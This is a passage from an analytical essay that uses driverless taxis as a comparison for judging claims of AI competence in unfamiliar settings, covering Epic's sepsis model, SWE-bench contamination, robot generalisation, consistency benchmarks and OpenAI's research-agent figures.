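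The improvement may not have come from the local retraining, because Epic had also switched to a different type of model and corrected earlier problems with its method. Since every site retrained, Wong and colleagues say they cannot tell how the model would have done without it. Outsiders likewise cannot tell how much fresh preparation helped a taxi company that enters a new city with newer software as well. Hospitals could test the effect of retraining much more easily. The four sites had already kept the old version scoring patients in the background, and a hospital could do the same with a copy of the new version that it had not retrained.

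Even after retraining, the hospitals needed different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer of its cases, probably far fewer. Michigan and Oregon are also referral centers, where sepsis more often develops late in a long and complicated stay. Those cases are harder to predict, just as some streets are harder to drive, so the gap between 0.82 and 0.92 partly reflects differences between patients as well as how well the model transferred.

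The last column of the table works like a driving system's operating limits. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, and left out anyone who developed sepsis in that window. At Michigan this removed 30.1% of the cases. If one counts them as missed, the model caught

$$0.60 \times (1 - 0.301) \approx 42\%$$

of Michigan's sepsis cases instead of 60%. At Emory, where a blood count was more often ready in time, the same correction gives 54%. The exclusion is sensible for judging the software, but a hospital deciding whether to buy it needs the lower figure.

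The count of failures is also incomplete, because the study's definition of sepsis requires doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. If both the model and the doctors overlooked a patient with sepsis, the study does not count a miss. An alert could also have prompted the orders that later confirmed it. Wong and colleagues think this probably had little effect, since the sepsis rate did not change when the new version was introduced. But failures can also go uncounted when outsiders study school bus violations, wherever the buses have no cameras.

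By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organizations were still using the first. The second version's spread is fair evidence that Epic can repeat the preparation at scale, but it doesn't show how much work each repetition takes. The outside evidence covers four of the 95 organizations, and Epic gave the researchers its own accuracy figures in a video meeting.

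### New codebases and new homes

Coding agents may also do better on projects they saw in training. SWE-bench, a standard test, gives a model real bug reports from public software projects and checks whether it can fix the code. Those projects are on the open internet, where AI developers collect training data. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam gave models only the text of the bug report and asked which file contained the bug. The best model named the right file up to 76% of the time for projects in the benchmark, but at most 53% of the time for projects outside it.

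A good guesser can evidently do well from the bug report alone, since people often mention the part of the program that misbehaves. The extra 23 points seem to come from memory of the projects, much like the driving models' advantage on streets that a training drive had passed. But the evidence is weaker than in driving, where Poh and colleagues could train the same model twice, on different streets, and compare the two versions on identical scenes. Nobody outside the major AI companies can afford to do that with a leading language model, so we can't rule out that the projects outside the benchmark had less helpful bug reports.

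The strongest reason for optimism about AI systems in places they weren't prepared for comes from tests of robots. In *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported a test close to the experiment nobody has run with driverless cars. It trained a model on recordings from about 100 homes, along with other data, and then had robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside the training data. The model did roughly as well as a version whose training had included the test homes. Performance improved as the company added homes to the training data, which fits the driving research on the value of training in many cities.

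If that result holds more widely, local preparation matters less once a system has trained in enough different places. But a tidying robot can recover from mistakes more easily than a taxi, since it can drop a sponge and try again. The test also covered only a few homes and tasks lasting minutes, so it shows that skill can transfer, but not whether the robot could work unsupervised for a year.

### Does the system succeed every time?

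A taxi has to handle the same junction safely every day, so a single safe crossing proves very little. Likewise, one correct answer is little evidence that a language model can reliably answer questions that most people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 such questions, for example how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that the questions come in 136 families of four, in which three variants change the wording, objects or layout of the first.

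The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. The highest score was 92.4%, from GPT-6.2 Astra.

Most of that fall needs no special explanation. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes occur at random, the chance of four right answers in a row is

$$0.97^4 \approx 88.5\%$$

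The lower score therefore mainly shows how quickly a small error rate adds up, and it isn't evidence that the variants were harder than the originals. At 97% accuracy, a user has about an even chance of seeing at least one mistake within 23 questions.

Kelly and colleagues compare 12 models in detail. When one success in several attempts was enough, every model managed between 98.5% and 100% of the families. When the models had to succeed consistently, their scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A developer who shows only the best of several attempts could therefore make the worst of these models look about as good as the best. Wayve's count of cities has the same weakness, because it doesn't show how consistently the system drives in each city.

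However, the scores probably understate how the models do on ordinary simple requests, because these questions are not a fair sample of easy ones. Each family began with a question that at least one of five earlier models had failed in four tries, which is like testing a new car only at junctions where an older one went wrong.

Choosing questions that models fail can also select questions whose official answers are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined 50,000 questions about images for which several people had supplied answers. People disputed the official answer to 20% of all questions with numerical answers, but to 52% of those that every model failed. For most other open questions, the share rose from 34% to 79%. This problem probably affects *Humanity's First Exam* much less, because one failure by one model was enough to admit a question, and the five best models got every family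 of questions right at least some of the time, which would be unlikely if many official answers were wrong.

Consistency is also different from transfer. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes between a model that behaves the same when researchers repeat a prompt and one that behaves the same when they change irrelevant details. In driving, the first test would be crossing the same junction twice, and the second would be crossing it with different cars parked at the side. A system could pass both tests perfectly and still fail in a new city. But if it fails either one, a buyer can predict little about its next attempt from a good average, even in a city where it already drives.

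### Is driving a misleading comparison?

Driving probably exaggerates the difficulties that other AI systems face in unfamiliar situations. A language model's training data covers far more of the world than any fleet's recordings, so a request is less likely to be completely unfamiliar. The model has typically been trained on text about nearly every trade before its first customer uses it, while a driving company may expand from a few cities to dozens.

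Training on such broad data improves the models but makes public tests less reliable. When a developer trains on most of the public internet, few public tests remain unseen, and the SWE-bench result shows what can happen. Performance on a private codebase or an unpublished hospital record is therefore better evidence.

Waymo decides which streets its cars attempt, while chatbots have no geofence and users can ask them anything from the first day. Users still set limits by no longer assigning tasks they have seen a system fail. A programmer who has watched an agent ruin a database migration twice will do the third one by hand, and from then on the agent's record no longer includes migrations. Being open to any request therefore doesn't show that chatbots have passed a harder test than self-driving taxis. Their limits are also harder to see, because taxi companies publish a map of where their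 cars will go and chatbot users don't publish which tasks they have stopped assigning.

The best objection concerns the price of an error. Suppose a task would take a person three hours, an agent completes it 46% of the time, and checking its work takes 20 minutes. On average the agent saves

$$0.46 \times 180 - 20 \approx 63 \text{ minutes}$$

It would be a mistake to require every AI system to be as reliable as a driverless car before calling it competent. An agent that fails more than half the time can be well worth using, while a taxi that failed on half its trips would be useless at any price.

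But the calculation depends on a person checking the agent's work. That makes the agent resemble driver assistance, and its good results don't show how it would do unsupervised. Checking can also become a burden. At the four health systems, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 sepsis alerts for each case that developed within 12 hours. Each false alarm is a small burden, but a nurse who gets dozens of them has good reason to stop checking.

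Reporting rules also differ. A self-driving taxi company must report every serious crash to the federal government within days. California has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, but that law concerns catastrophes and near misses, and no rule like the federal crash order covers wrong answers or broken code. This difference limits how directly the driving record applies to other AI systems, but it is no reason to trust their developers' claims more.

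Writers have also used self-driving cars to argue about the pace of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They cited self-driving cars as a case where safety slowed the move from prototype to product. Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that doctors, lawyers and programmers had already adopted chatbots very quickly.

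Waymo's history is a reason to be careful with the comparison, because the long delay before its first cities was a poor guide to how fast it later expanded. At the end of 2024, four years after opening to everyone in its first city, the service was open to everyone in three. At that pace it would have reached about four cities by October 2026, but it had reached 13.

Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that serious errors slow a technology down, and their critics are right that in many uses of language models, errors aren't serious enough to do this. Neither point changes the evidence a developer would need before claiming that its system works in places that are new to it.

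### What should one ask about a claim of general competence?

Five questions would have caught most of the misunderstandings in driving, and they apply to other systems with little change.

1. Which places were unseen? New examples from a familiar codebase or hospital don't count. If the developer can't say what was in the training data, a private or very recent test is the next best thing.
2. What did people prepare there? Retraining, special instructions, a hand-picked threshold and a human who steps in are all legitimate, but the claim then covers the system together with that help.
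3. What did the developer leave out? Some say so openly. OpenAI described its examples of scientists working with GPT-5 as curated illustrations and not a systematic sample. Such examples can prove that something is possible but can't show how often it happens.
4. Who counts the failures, and would they notice one? Austin's school district found Waymo's illegal passes because it had cameras on its own buses. A developer that defines, detects and publishes its own failures can be honest and still miss many.
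5. Over how much use? A spotless record proves as little here as it does for Waymo's serious-injury crashes in Atlanta. A hundred flawless tasks are compatible with one failure in 33, and it takes about 3,000 to rule out one in a thousand.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) presents the evidence and, unusually, a fair amount of the method.

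OpenAI's researchers gave the agents real tasks that they wanted done, and in this respect the test is well ahead of most benchmarks. The codebase is also largely private, so the tasks were new to the agents. But they all came from a familiar setting, one company with one set of tools, and the company could adapt the tools and the agents to each other. This doesn't weaken OpenAI's claim as worded, because the intern only has to work at OpenAI. It would matter if someone cited the result as evidence about a drug company's laboratory or a bank's software.

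People did much of the preparation, and researchers chose which tasks to hand over and still set the priorities. In the six months before the announcement, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The definition allows this, since an intern works under direction. But the result is closer to supervised driving than to a driverless service, and the word "automated" could easily suggest otherwise.

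OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, agents clearly completed 40 and clearly failed 40, and the other 20 were uncertain. The reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. It is hard to guess whether the reported rate is too high or too low, because a researcher might drop a hopeless attempt without comment or use a good one without saying so.

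An AI system did the counting by reading the record of each task and judging how it ended. This is probably the only practical way to grade so many tasks, but the system's judgments depend on what the record contains. When Jang's language model had only the companies' accounts, it missed most of the crashes in which the automated car had hit the other party. OpenAI counted only tasks where it could find evidence of the true outcome, which should help.

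By mid-August the agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human researcher. That is ample experience, which Waymo still lacked in Atlanta after its first 8.6 million miles there, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each success rate is based on.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes newer figures that OpenAI published on November 18. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Few measures of driving have improved as much in seven months.

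The agents' average success rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. From August to mid-October, they succeeded without help on 79% of the tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. With equal numbers of both, the average would be 52%. If researchers then assigned four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign. Such a change could also hide progress, if researchers responded to better agents by giving them harder work.

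Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. They wrote the report for METR, an independent group that tests AI models.

OpenAI's claim is well supported for tasks of a few hours. The agents do useful research work under direction, and they need less help each month. There is less evidence for tasks of a few days, which the definition includes, because neither set of figures quoted here gives a success rate for tasks that long. Longer tasks also give errors more chances to accumulate. If an agent had a 35% chance of getting through each day of a three-day task without help, and the days were independent, it would finish the whole task unaided about 4% of the time. It could do far better if a person corrected its course each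 evening, which is the arrangement OpenAI says it was aiming for.
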